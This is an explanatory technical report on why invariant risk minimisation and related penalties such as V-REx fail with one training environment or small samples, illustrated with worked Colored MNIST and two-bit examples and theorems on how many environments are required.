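# Why invariant learning fails with few samples or a single training environment

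## What invariant learning does and what its penalty measures

Invariant learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train models to keep working when the data change. An ordinary model learns any pattern that helps it predict, including patterns that exist only because of how the data were collected. Invariant learning takes training data from several sources and penalises the model for relying on patterns that differ between sources. The best-known method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), dates from 2019 and is still used, for example in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies it to text classification. With a single source, or with few examples from each, invariant learning often does no better than ordinary training, and researchers disagree about why.

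### Cows, camels and environments

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced IRM with a thought experiment about a neural network trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the cow pictures show green pasture and most of the camel pictures show desert, so the network can get nearly all of them right by classifying the landscape. It then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a beach. The real experiment usually cited with this example is *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which used images from twenty camera traps, each fixed in one place so that its background hardly changes. Recognition systems did very well at the locations where they had trained and poorly at new ones, and classifiers had the most trouble.

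Invariant learning uses information about where each picture came from. Suppose that 80 per cent of the cow pictures from one country show pasture, and 90 per cent of those from another. In the pooled data, grass is simply a good clue that a picture shows a cow. Keeping the two collections separate reveals that the strength of this clue varies by country, while the shape of a cow is equally informative in both. Practitioners usually destroy this information by shuffling their data. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, whose makers mixed the writers so that the training and test sets would look alike.

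An *environment*, then, is a source or condition of data collection, written $e$, with its own distribution $P(X^e, Y^e)$ over inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. The *risk* of a predictor $f$ in that environment is its expected loss there, $R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)]$, where $\ell$ scores a prediction against the true label. Ordinary training goes by the name of *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM). It pools the data and ignores where each example came from; for environments of equal size it solves

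$$\min_f \sum_{e} R^e(f),$$

with averages over the training examples standing in for the expectations. The goal of invariant learning is harder. It seeks a predictor whose worst risk is low over a much larger set of environments, most of which nobody has sampled.

A feature is *invariant* if its relation to the label is the same in every environment considered, and *spurious* if it predicts the label in training through a relation that changes between environments. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$. Let $X_1$ have variance $\sigma^2$, let $Y$ equal $X_1$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and let $X_2$ equal $Y$ plus noise of variance 1, where $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. A regression of $Y$ on $X_1$ alone has coefficient 1 in both environments. A regression on both variables gives $X_2$ the weight $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$,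 which is 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second, so $X_2$ is spurious. ERM still gives $X_2$ a large weight because it predicts $Y$ very well in training. If a later environment sets $X_2$ to arbitrarily large values, the error can be arbitrarily large.

The *support* of a distribution is the set of values that occur with positive probability, and environments have common support where these sets coincide or overlap. *Interpolation* means fitting every training example perfectly. A network can interpolate and still learn the wrong thing. Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, describes one that reaches zero training error on the cows and camels by classifying the landscape and memorising the exceptions.

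### The test that came first

The idea of sorting features by their stability is older than IRM. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turned it into a statistical procedure, invariant causal prediction, for finding which of several measured variables directly cause an outcome $Y$. If an experimenter disturbs anything in the system except $Y$ itself, the relation between $Y$ and its full set of direct causes stays the same, but its relation to other sets of variables may change. The procedure therefore tests, for every subset of the variables, including the empty one, whether a linear regression of $Y$ on that subset has the same coefficients and error distribution in all environments.

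Peters and colleagues offer two versions of the test. One fits the regression on all environments but one and checks whether its prediction errors in the remaining environment are larger than chance would explain. The other, which is faster, fits a single regression to the data from all environments and compares the mean and variance of the residuals between environments. In both versions, the variables identified as causes are those included in every subset that passes the test. In gene-knockout data, for example, the activity of one gene (YMR321C) varied clearly more under intervention than without it, which rules out the empty subset. After conditioning on a second gene (YPL273W), Peters and colleagues found no significant difference.

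With tests at the 5 per cent level, the true set of causes passes its test with probability at least 95 per cent, and whenever it passes, it contains the intersection of the accepted subsets. The risk of identifying a false cause is therefore at most 5 per cent, however similar the environments are. With a single environment, nothing can shift, so the empty subset passes and the procedure identifies no causes. IRM has no comparable way to abstain, because it returns a trained predictor whether or not the data could separate the invariant features from the spurious ones.

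Arjovsky and colleagues had practical reasons for wanting an alternative to this procedure. The number of subsets doubles with each additional variable. The procedure also assumes that the measured variables are the right candidates for causes, which makes it poorly suited to images, because individual pixels don't cause an animal to be a cow. And it rejects the correct subset if the noise in $Y$ is larger in one environment than in another, as in the example with $X_1$ and $X_2$.

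### From the IRM constraint to the IRMv1 penalty

IRM keeps the comparison across environments and lets the model build its own variables. It splits the predictor into a representation $\Phi$, which turns an input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. The problem is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every training environment } e.$$

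Here $w \circ \Phi$ means applying $\Phi$ first and then $w$, and $\bar w$ ranges over all possible classifiers. The constraint requires that, in each environment $e$, no other classifier using the features $\Phi$ has lower risk than $w$. If $\Phi$ keeps the colour of the landscape, the best classifier differs between the two countries, so no single $w$ satisfies the constraint in both. For squared loss and for cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification, the constraint means that the average label among examples with $\Phi(X)=h$ is the same in any two environments where the feature value $h$ occurs. A representation that discards everything also satisfies the constraint, so the objective includes the sum of risks to rule it out.

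The problem is hard to solve in this form because every constraint contains its own optimisation. Arjovsky and colleagues turn it into a usable version, IRMv1, in a few steps.

They first swap the constraint for a penalty, weighted by a number $\lambda$, on how far $w$ is from optimal in each environment. The obvious measure is the squared distance between $w$ and the best linear classifier for that environment, and it behaves badly. Take the features $X_1$ and $c X_2$ from the earlier example and shrink $c$ towards zero. The best classifier compensates with an ever larger weight on the second feature, so the distance explodes just before $c=0$, the point where the representation becomes invariant. Least-squares theory offers a way round. The best linear classifier satisfies the normal equations, $\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\,w = \mathbb{E}[\Phi Y]$, and one can measure by how much $w$ violates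 them without ever solving for the best classifier:

$$\big\| \mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top]\, w - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e)\,Y^e] \big\|^2 .$$

This quantity is smooth, and it is zero exactly when $w$ is optimal. It has a loophole, though. Dividing $\Phi$ by a thousand and multiplying $w$ by a thousand leaves the predictions as they were and makes the penalty almost vanish. Arjovsky and colleagues close it by fixing $w$ in advance and training only $\Phi$. For linear predictors they prove that a single fixed number is enough, so they set $w = 1.0$ and let $\Phi$ output the prediction itself. The last step is to notice that the violation of the normal equations is, up to a constant factor, the derivative of the risk with respect to $w$. A derivative makes sense for other losses too, and so they arrive at

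$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w|w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big]. \qquad \text{(IRMv1)}$$

The first term is the ERM loss. $\nabla_{w|w=1.0}$ is the derivative with respect to $w$ at $w = 1.0$, and $\lambda$ sets how much predictive accuracy to trade for invariance. At $\lambda = 0$ the formula is ERM.

In plain terms, the penalty measures whether the predictions have the right overall scale in each environment. Imagine a dial that multiplies every output of the model by $w$. If turning the dial slightly away from 1 would lower the loss in some environment, the penalty is positive. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, spell out why checking the slope suffices: squared loss and cross-entropy are convex in $w$, so a zero slope at 1.0 means that no other setting of the dial does better. With the loss $\tfrac12(\Phi(X)-Y)^2$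 the slope is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\Phi(X^e) - Y^e)\,\Phi(X^e)\big],$$

the average product of the model's error and its output. That is one number per environment, and a rather indirect sign of whether the model has used the grass.

*V-REx*, from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), compares the losses themselves:

$$\min_f \ \beta \,\mathrm{Var}\big(\{R^1(f), \dots, R^m(f)\}\big) + \sum_{e=1}^{m} R^e(f). \qquad \text{(V-REx)}$$

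Here $m$ is the number of training environments, $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance of their risks, and $\beta$ has the same role as $\lambda$ in IRMv1. A model that relies on grass has a lower loss in environments where grass is a more reliable clue, so unequal losses suggest that the model is using a spurious feature. V-REx penalizes only differences in average loss, whereas invariant causal prediction requires the whole distribution of errors to match across environments. V-REx works poorly when one environment is noisier than the others, because equalizing the losses then makes the model predict worse than it could on the cleaner data. In the rest of this report, *invariance penalty* means any such added term.

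### Colored MNIST in two bits

Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST, a dataset in which they could control how misleading colour was as a clue to the label. They give the digits 0 to 4 one label and the digits 5 to 9 the other, then flip a quarter of the labels at random, so a classifier that recognises every digit would predict the label correctly only 75 per cent of the time. They then colour each image red or green to match its resulting label, except in a fraction $p_e$ of cases. The value of $p_e$ is 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment. Colour therefore predicts the label better than shape does in both training environments, but usually indicates the wrong label in the test environment.

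A network trained with ERM scored 87.4 per cent in training and 17.1 per cent at test. With IRMv1, it scored 70.8 in training and 66.9 at test, not far below the 73.0 that a network reached at test when it saw only grey images. V-REx, with the same training settings, scored 68.7 at test. However, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that Arjovsky and colleagues chose the training settings for IRMv1 using the test environment, which a real user would not have. When the V-REx experiments used only training environments to choose the settings, on a benchmark suite with its own version of Colored MNIST, the accuracies of ERM, IRM and V-REx were within 0.3 percentage points of one another. The original result shows that the penalty can lead to a good predictor, but it leaves open whether someone could have found that predictor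 from the training data alone.

Kamath and colleagues removed the effects of tuning, networks and sampling by reducing the task to two bits. The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The digit bit $X_1$ is $-Y$ with probability 0.25 and $Y$ otherwise. The colour bit $X_2$ is $-Y$ with probability $p_e$ and $Y$ otherwise, where $p_e$ is again 0.1 and 0.2 in training and 0.9 at test. The loss is $\tfrac12(f(X)-Y)^2$, and the data are unlimited, so every expectation is exact.

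We can then work out ERM's predictions by hand. In the pooled data, the colour bit is wrong 15 per cent of the time. When both bits are $+1$, the label $+1$ has weight $0.75 \times 0.85 = 0.6375$ and the label $-1$ has weight $0.25 \times 0.15 = 0.0375$. The best prediction under squared loss is the average label, $0.6/0.675 = 0.889$. The other entries follow the same way.

| Digit bit | Colour bit | ERM prediction | IRM prediction |
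|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.889 | 0.5 |
| +1 | −1 | −0.308 | 0.5 |
| −1 | +1 | 0.308 | −0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.889 | −0.5 |

Where the bits disagree, the sign of the ERM prediction follows the colour. IRM's constraint depends on whether a feature gives the same average label in both environments. When the digit bit is $+1$, the average label is $1 - 2 \times 0.25 = 0.5$ in each. When the colour bit is $+1$, the average is $1 - 2p_e$, which is 0.8 in one environment and 0.6 in the other, so a representation that passes on the colour breaks the constraint. The remaining options are to predict from the digit or to predict zero throughout, and predicting from the digit gives the lower loss.

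In the test environment, the ERM predictor gets the sign wrong 90 per cent of the time and has a loss of 0.985, which is worse than the 0.5 from always predicting zero. The IRM predictor has a loss of 0.375, the same as in training.

With the same numbers, the IRMv1 slope for the ERM predictor is $-0.042$ in the environment where colour is more reliable and $+0.042$ in the other, so scaling the predictions up would lower the loss in the first and scaling them down would lower it in the second. For the digit-only predictor both slopes are zero. V-REx also yields the digit-only predictor when $\beta$ is large enough, because that predictor's training loss is 0.375 in both environments, whereas the ERM predictor's losses are 0.167 and 0.269. The IRMv1 slopes are small, however. Their squares add up to a penalty of only 0.0036, while ERM's total training loss is lower by 0.314, so $\lambda$ must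 exceed about 87 before the digit-only predictor scores better, which is not an obstacle when the expectations are exact.

Kamath and colleagues prove that two environments are enough here. For any fixed predictor, the slope is a straight-line function of $p_e$, so if it is zero at two values of $p_e$, it is zero at all of them. A predictor that passes at 0.1 and 0.2 therefore also passes at 0.9. A single environment gives only one such value, and the ERM predictor for that environment passes there too, because ERM has already set the dial to its best position.

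### Five accounts of what goes missing

Real problems are seldom of this kind, and the literature gives five explanations for why the method fails on them. The first is that the training environments vary too little. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) ties *identifiability*, meaning whether unlimited data would single out the invariant features, to a measure of how much the environments differ. The second is that there are too few samples, so noise in the estimated penalty hides the small differences on which the method depends. The third is that a model that fits the training data perfectly can bring its loss and its penalty to zero in every training environment, whichever features it uses. The fourth is a lack of common support, because a condition that compares labels only at feature values shared between environments has no effect where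 they share none. The fifth is that the penalty itself is flawed. In a slightly altered two-bit example from Kamath and colleagues, it is zero for a predictor that uses the colour, even with unlimited data from any number of environments.

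## The view that varied environments are missing

Lopez-Paz calls IRM "doubly underspecified" in practice, because training covers only some of the environments that matter and only finitely many examples from each. The first explanation for the failure is the missing environments. The strongest version of this view is that no amount of data from a single environment can separate spurious features from invariant ones, and that adding environments with the same distribution doesn't help.

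The two-bit model shows why this holds for any learning method. Kamath and colleagues write an environment as a pair of error rates, first the digit's and then the colour's. Suppose all the training data come from (0.25, 0.1), where the digit bit disagrees with the label 25 per cent of the time and the colour bit 10 per cent. Two worlds could have produced these data. In one, the digit's error rate is 25 per cent everywhere and the colour's varies, so the digit is the invariant feature. In the other, the colour's error rate is 10 per cent everywhere and the digit's varies, so the colour is the invariant feature. A method that sees the same examples in both worlds returns the same predictor in both. If that predictor follows the colour, it fails in the first world when the colour's error rate rises to 90 per cent. If it follows the digit, it fails in the second world when the digit's error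 rate rises in the same way. More examples would give more precise estimates of the two error rates, but would not show which one changes in other environments. Kamath and colleagues trained networks on both kinds of problem, using the usual Colored MNIST and a flipped version in which colour is the stable clue.

Most people would bet on the digit, but they'd be using knowledge that isn't in the data. Mathematical assumptions can also supply information that the data lacks. Peters and colleagues cite several results showing that the direction of causation can be identified from a single distribution if the noise is non-Gaussian, the relations are nonlinear, or the error variances are all equal. The claim therefore applies only when no such assumptions are made. IRM makes none of them and relies on differences between environments instead.

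### The proof for one environment

With one environment, IRM, IRMv1 and V-REx all have the ERM predictor $f^*$ as their solution, which is the predictor that minimises the risk $R$ in that environment.

For IRM, split $f^*$ into a representation and a classifier, $f^* = w^* \circ \Phi^*$, and suppose that it violates the constraint. Then some other classifier $\bar w$ does better on the same features:

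$$R(\bar w \circ \Phi^*) < R(w^* \circ \Phi^*) = R(f^*).$$

But $\bar w \circ \Phi^*$ is itself a predictor, so $f^*$ would not have the lowest risk, which is a contradiction. Hence $f^*$ satisfies the constraint. IRM minimises the same risk as ERM over a smaller set of predictors that still contains $f^*$, so it also returns $f^*$. *Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) draws the same conclusion directly from the definition of invariance, which for one environment amounts to minimising the training risk.

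For IRMv1, consider $R(w \cdot f^*)$ as a function of the dial $w$. Every rescaled version of $f^*$ is a predictor that ERM could have chosen, so this function has its minimum at $w = 1$, and its slope there is zero. For any other predictor $f$ and any weight $\lambda \ge 0$,

$$R(f^*) + \lambda \cdot 0 \;\le\; R(f) \;\le\; R(f) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w|w=1.0} R(w \cdot f) \big\|^2 .$$

So $f^*$ minimises the whole objective. Raising $\lambda$ a millionfold makes no difference, because it multiplies zero.

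With one training environment, the V-REx penalty is the variance of a single risk, which is zero for every predictor. The objective is therefore $R(f)$, the same as ERM's, for any $\beta$.

These steps also apply when $R$ is the average loss on a training set, whether the set holds fifty images or fifty million. In practice, a network may not reach the minimum of $R$ if it stops training early or if its weights are regularized. The IRMv1 slope is then not quite zero and the penalty has some effect, but the penalty still carries no information about whether grass would be a good clue in another country.

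Several environments with identical distributions are no better than one. They have the same losses and slopes, so the variance is zero and $f^*$ passes in all of them. Zhou and colleagues call this zero diversity. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that two random subsets of one large dataset have this problem; splitting the data by a chosen variable can create real differences, but may destroy the invariance the method is meant to find.

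### Four predictors with no penalty

In the single training environment (0.25, 0.1), the digit and colour bits agree 70 per cent of the time. When both are $+1$, the label $+1$ has weight $0.75 \times 0.9 = 0.675$ and the label $-1$ has weight $0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.025$, so the average label is $0.65/0.70 = 0.929$. When the digit bit is $+1$ and the colour bit is $-1$, the weights are $0.075$ and $0.225$, and the average is $-0.5$. The other two cases are the same with the signs reversed. ERM predicts these averages, so it follows the colour whenever the bits disagree.

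The IRMv1 slope is the average product of error and output. The errors of the best predictor that uses both colour and digit average to zero within each of the four combinations of bits, so its slope is zero. The slope is also zero for the best predictor that uses only the colour, the best one that uses only the digit, and the one that always outputs zero.

| Predictor | Loss in (0.25, 0.1) | IRMv1 penalty there | Loss in (0.25, 0.9) |
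|---|---|---|---|
| Both bits (ERM) | 0.161 | 0 | 1.181 |
| Colour only | 0.180 | 0 | 1.460 |
| Digit only | 0.375 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Neither | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |

The penalty is the same for all four predictors, so they differ only in training loss, which is lowest for the two that do worst in the test environment. The ERM predictor also does worse there than the one trained on the pooled environments in the previous section, which had a test loss of 0.985. This is because colour is a better clue in this training environment than in the pool.

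These four are not the only predictors that escape the penalty. Consider all predictors of the form $w_1 X_1 + w_2 X_2$, which include every row of the table (ERM has $w_1 = 0.214$ and $w_2 = 0.714$). Setting the slope to zero gives

$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 0.8\,w_1 w_2 = 0.5\,w_1 + 0.8\,w_2 ,$$

which is an ellipse in the plane of $w_1$ and $w_2$. Every point on it has zero penalty. A second environment, (0.25, 0.2), has its own ellipse, with 0.6 in place of each 0.8. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves $w_1 w_2 = w_2$, so either $w_2 = 0$ or $w_1 = 1$. The second option would require $w_2^2 = -0.5$, so $w_2$ must be zero, and $w_1$ is then either 0 or 0.5. Only the last two rows of the table survive, and the digit-only predictor has the lower loss. At the old ERM predictor, the slope in the new environment is 0.112.

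### A method that abstains

Invariant causal prediction also learns nothing from a single environment, but its output shows this. The empty subset passes the test, so the procedure returns no causes. Peters and colleagues point out that when the environments are identical and the variables are jointly Gaussian, every other subset passes too, because the errors of a Gaussian regression are always independent of its inputs and here have the same distribution in every environment.

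The example in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$ makes the contrast concrete. Keep only the environment with $\sigma^2 = 10$. The four subsets of $\{X_1, X_2\}$ all pass, and they leave these error variances:

- with neither variable, 20
- with $X_1$ alone, 10
- with $X_2$ alone, 0.95
- with both, 0.91

Invariant causal prediction reports no causes. A linear model trained with IRMv1 returns the regression on both variables, with weight 0.91 on $X_2$, the effect, and 0.09 on $X_1$, the cause. Nothing in the output distinguishes this from a success, and the penalty is zero, as it would be for a truly invariant predictor.

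Abstaining has drawbacks too. Arjovsky and colleagues compared the methods on a larger version of this example, with ten causes, ten effects and three training environments, in some cases with hidden variables or with the inputs mixed together. Invariant causal prediction rejected most variables as causes, so it correctly put little weight on the effects, but its estimates for the real causes were far off, and IRM outperformed it by a large margin. An empty set is also little use to someone who needs a prediction, but it is the right answer to what a single environment reveals about causes. A penalty method would benefit from a similar check before training starts.

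### How many environments are enough

The ellipses suggest a rule of thumb: each new environment adds one equation that the predictor must satisfy, and so removes one degree of freedom. Arjovsky and colleagues turned this into a theorem for linear models. The label is $Y^e = Z_1^e \cdot \gamma + \varepsilon^e$, where $Z_1$ holds the invariant features and the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and is independent of them. The learner sees $d$ inputs $X^e$, a linear scrambling of $Z_1$ with other features $Z_2$ that may be correlated with the noise in any way. It must be possible to recover $Z_1$ from $X$ by a linear map. The theorem concerns a linear representation of rank $r$, meaning one that keeps $r$ independent combinations of the inputs. It requires the training environments to lie in *linear general position*, which means that their number exceeds

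$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

and that, for every non-zero vector $x$,

$$\dim \operatorname{span} \Big\{ \mathbb{E}[X^e X^{e\top}]\,x - \mathbb{E}[X^e \varepsilon^e] \Big\}_{e} > d - r .$$

In the second condition, for each choice of $x$, each environment contributes one vector, and these vectors must span more than $d - r$ dimensions. Copying an existing environment doesn't help because it contributes the same vector. Environments with unrelated covariances almost always satisfy the condition. If it holds, any representation of rank $r$ that has a common optimal classifier across the training environments also has one across all environments.

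With ten causes and ten effects, $d$ is 20, and a representation that keeps only the causes has rank 10, so the theorem requires more than 12 environments. The experiment with these dimensions used three, and IRM still came much closer to the true weights than ERM in most cases. Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem "pessimistic" and suspect that two environments are often enough because, in many problems, no other representation gives matching average labels in both. They could not find a version of general position for nonlinear models.

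Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, object that the theorem doesn't connect the rank $r$ to what IRM minimises, or cover what happens with fewer environments than it requires. The number of environments required also depends on the number of raw inputs. Colored MNIST images have 392 inputs, so a linear representation of rank 10 would need 422 environments.

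Their own theorem depends only on the number of spurious features. In their model, the label is $+1$ or $-1$, and each feature is Gaussian with a mean that changes sign with the label. The $d_c$ invariant features have the same means and variance in every environment; the $d_e$ spurious ones have means $\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$ that depend on the environment. The learner sees a linear mixture of all of them, with unlimited samples from $E$ environments. Apart from degenerate cases, solving the IRM problem yields the predictor that makes the best use of the invariant features alone exactly when

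$$E > d_e .$$

If $E \le d_e$ and the vectors $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, some predictor that uses spurious features satisfies the constraint and has lower training risk. A single environment is therefore enough only when there are no spurious features.

The proof is constructive, and a small example shows how it works. Suppose two spurious features, grass and fences, tend to accompany cows. Each has variance 1, and its mean is positive for cows and equally negative for camels. In the first country, the mean for cows is 3 for grass and 1 for fences. In the second, it is 1 for grass and 3 for fences. Each feature's mean changes between the countries, so IRM would reject either one alone. Their sum, however, has mean 4 and variance 2 in both. The best weight on such a feature is twice its mean divided by its variance, which is 4 in both countries, so the sum satisfies the constraint.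 In a third country, with means of 1 for grass and $-3$ for fences, the sum has mean $-2$ for cows, so a positive value now suggests a camel. If the training data had included this country, no combination of grass and fences would have satisfied the constraint. More spurious features can be combined in more ways, so ruling out every combination takes more environments.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that, below the threshold, a predictor built entirely from spurious features can satisfy the constraint and make fewer training errors than the invariant one. In the example with two countries and equally many cows and camels, this happens whenever the mean of the shape feature is less than 2.83 times its standard deviation. For images, they expect $d_e$ to be far larger than any realistic number of environments. The theorem is exact only within their model, but the same failure is plausible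 well beyond it, because photographs contain many background details that a predictor could combine.

Part of the need for many environments comes from IRM itself. *Iterative Feature Matching* (2021) studies a similar model with an extra structural assumption. Its method looks for features whose distributions match across environments, and the number of environments it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious dimensions. Under the same assumption, the number that ERM and IRM need still grows linearly.

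### When two environments suffice

Kamath and colleagues show that far fewer environments are enough in the two-bit model. By their Proposition 5, any two distinct environments with the same digit error rate determine which predictors are invariant in all such environments. The previous section gave the argument for the IRMv1 slope. For the full IRM constraint, they check every set of inputs that a representation might map to the same value. The four combinations of bits form 15 non-empty sets, and the average label is independent of the colour's error rate in only five: the two with a fixed digit, the set where the bits agree, the set where they disagree, and the set of all four. An invariant representation can therefore encode the digit, whether the bits agree, or nothing. Only the digit is useful, because the other two options lead to a prediction of zero.

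This positive result depends on how the environments outside the training set relate to those inside it, and Proposition 7 gives an example in which generalisation fails badly. Kamath and colleagues build a continuous path of environments, indexed by $\theta$ between 0 and 1. Up to $\theta = \tfrac14$, the digit's error rate stays at 0.1 while the colour's rises from 0 to 0.3. After that, the colour's error rate stays at 0.3 while the digit's rises from 0.1 towards 1. A learner that trains on all of the infinitely many environments in the first quarter correctly concludes that the digit is invariant there, but at $\theta = 0.9$ the digit is wrong 88 per cent of the time. More environments from the first quarter would not have helped, because the learner needed one with $\theta > \tfrac14$.

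Proposition 8 rules out such turns. It assumes that the probability of each input and label is an *analytic* function of the environment's parameters, so its values on any small region determine it everywhere. If there are finitely many possible inputs and labels, almost every choice of two or more training environments then identifies the predictors that satisfy the full IRM constraint in the whole family. The proof shows that if the average label over a set of inputs varies at all within the family, it is the same in two environments only for exceptional pairs. There are finitely many sets of inputs, so these pairs remain negligible overall. For the weaker condition behind IRMv1, the proof requires a continuum of training environments.

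This result is compatible with the threshold of $d_e + 1$ because the two results differ in what the learner can adjust. Gaussian features can be combined in a continuum of ways, so someone who knows the training environments can tune a combination until it matches in all of them, as with grass and fences. With two bits there are only a handful of representations, and a spurious one would match only by coincidence. Photographs are formally finite too, because a digital image has a limited number of possible values. But they allow so many representations that some spurious ones will almost certainly match too closely for any realistic sample to reveal the difference. The less favourable count, $d_e + 1$, is therefore the better guide for images in practice. It is also impossible to verify from the training environments that the family is analytic, since the path in Proposition 7 looks regular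 until it turns.

### Two auxiliary environments and a demanding condition

The most encouraging recent result comes from causal discovery, which is working out which variables cause which. Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, prove that a base environment and two auxiliary ones are enough to identify the full causal graph, for any number of variables and almost any nonlinear relations between them. The graph would be sufficient for prediction, since it shows which variables directly cause the label.

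In their model each variable is a function of its direct causes and a noise term of its own. The functions are the same in every environment, and the noise distributions change. With two variables, $X_1$ is just its noise $S_1$, and $X_2$ depends on $X_1$ and $S_2$. The method starts from the gradient of the log-density of the data and subtracts its value in an auxiliary environment $e$ from its value in the base environment. For $X_2$, which has no effects of its own, the difference is

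$$\Delta_e = \frac{\partial s_2}{\partial x_2} \cdot \frac{d}{d s_2}\Big[\log p^0(s_2) - \log p^e(s_2)\Big],$$

where $p^0$ and $p^e$ are the densities of the noise in the two environments. The first factor depends on the unknown causal function, but it is the same for both auxiliary environments, so it cancels in the ratio $\Delta_1/\Delta_2$. This is why the method needs two of them. The ratio depends only on $S_2$ and is therefore independent of $X_1$. The corresponding ratio for $X_1$ involves both noise terms and is not independent of $X_2$. A test of independence thus reveals which variable comes last in the causal order. The method removes it and repeats the procedure on the rest.

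The theorem assumes no causal loops, no hidden common causes, and noise that can be recovered exactly from the observed variables. Its most demanding condition is that the distribution of every noise term must shift across environments. If the noise in $X_2$ had the same distribution everywhere, $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ would both be zero and the ratio would be undefined.

The standard examples of invariant learning fail this condition. When $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$, the noise in $X_2$ has variance 1 in both environments. In the two-bit model, only the colour's error rate changes, and the digit is invariant because its error rate stays constant. The theorem also doesn't cover this model, because its variables are not continuous. Invariant causal prediction requires the opposite for the label, whose noise must have the same distribution in every environment.

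Montagna and Locatello acknowledge that the condition is strong for large graphs, and show that users can detect violations from the data. They also prove that, in a broad class of models, the condition fails only for a negligible set of parameter values, provided it holds for at least one value. This is reassuring if each new environment changes everything a little, but less so for camera traps, where a new location may change the background and leave much else unchanged.

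Their experiments satisfy the condition by design. They generated random graphs of 3 to 20 variables, shifted the noise between environments, and drew 3,000 observations from each. On a scale where 0 is a perfect causal order and random guessing scores about 0.5, their method scored about 0.1 with three variables and 0.3 with twenty. Four established methods that use a single distribution did no better than guessing, because the data did not meet those methods' assumptions about functions and noise. Using five or seven environments instead of three did not clearly improve the results, as the theorem predicts. Both the theorem and the experiments concern variables that someone has already measured separately. Pixels mix the underlying features in no causal order. Montagna and Locatello note that without such an order, the number of environments has to grow with the number of features to be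 recovered.

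## The view that samples are missing

Invariant learning may also fail because the training set gives too rough an estimate of each environment. Most results on how many environments are enough assume unlimited data from each one. Two environments may differ enough in principle to reveal that colour or grass is a spurious feature, but if each contributes only a few examples, the penalty is mostly noise, and minimising it does little to remove such features.

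### A small difference in a small sample

In the two-bit model, the colour's error rate is 0.1 in one training environment and 0.2 in the other. With $n$ examples from each, the standard error of the difference between the two observed rates is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.8}{n}} = \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}} .$$

With 50 examples per environment, the standard error is 0.071, so the true difference of 0.1 is only 1.4 standard errors. With 1,000 examples per environment, it is 6.3 standard errors.

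The digit's observed error rates also differ by chance, although the true rate is 0.25 in both environments. With 50 examples from each, the standard error of that difference is 0.087. In roughly one case in three, the digit then appears to vary more than the colour, and a learner that ignored sampling error would pick the wrong feature as invariant. With 1,000 examples from each, this happens less than once in 10,000 cases.

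IRMv1 makes the problem slightly worse by squaring the estimated slope. A squared estimate averages the square of the true value plus the estimate's variance, so noise raises the penalty on average. Over two environments, the penalty averages $0.375/n$ for the digit-only predictor, whose true penalty is zero, and $0.0036 + 0.276/n$ for the ERM predictor from the first section.

| Examples per environment | Average penalty, digit only | Average penalty, ERM |
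|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0075 | 0.0091 |
| 250 | 0.0015 | 0.0047 |
| 1,000 | 0.0004 | 0.0039 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.0036 |

With 50 examples, the right predictor's average penalty is twice the wrong predictor's true penalty. V-REx has a similar problem, because with that many examples the ERM predictor's losses of 0.167 and 0.269 are only about 1.3 standard errors apart.

To remove the upward bias, Arjovsky and colleagues suggest drawing two separate batches from the same environment and multiplying the slopes from one by the slopes from the other. The errors in the two batches are independent, so they cancel on average, but not in any particular sample. The estimate can even be negative, which a true squared slope never is. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) proposes workarounds, such as multiplying negative estimates by a negative constant, but says that the variance is unavoidable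 with or without the bias.

### Strict invariance collapses to zero

Kamath and colleagues show that enforcing a noisy penalty as strictly as possible backfires. The full IRM constraint requires average labels to match exactly across environments. In finite samples they almost never do, so the set of invariant predictors is very likely to be empty. The weaker condition behind IRMv1, a slope of zero in each environment, always has at least one solution. Predicting zero for every input satisfies it, because rescaling zero predictions does not change them.

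Kamath and colleagues give an example with three training environments, where the digit error rate is always 0.25 and the colour error rates are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. With these exact values, strict IRM finds the digit-only predictor. They then imitate sampling noise by shifting the digit and colour error rates slightly, to (0.245, 0.105), (0.255, 0.195) and (0.251, 0.302), and the strict version of IRMv1 returns the zero predictor. In the exact environments, a predictor that meets the IRMv1 condition in two environments also meets it in the third. The small shifts break that relation, leaving three separate conditions that only the zero predictor meets. Sampling about 7,500 examples per environment would typically shift the digit error rate by 0.005, so fairly large samples have this problem too.

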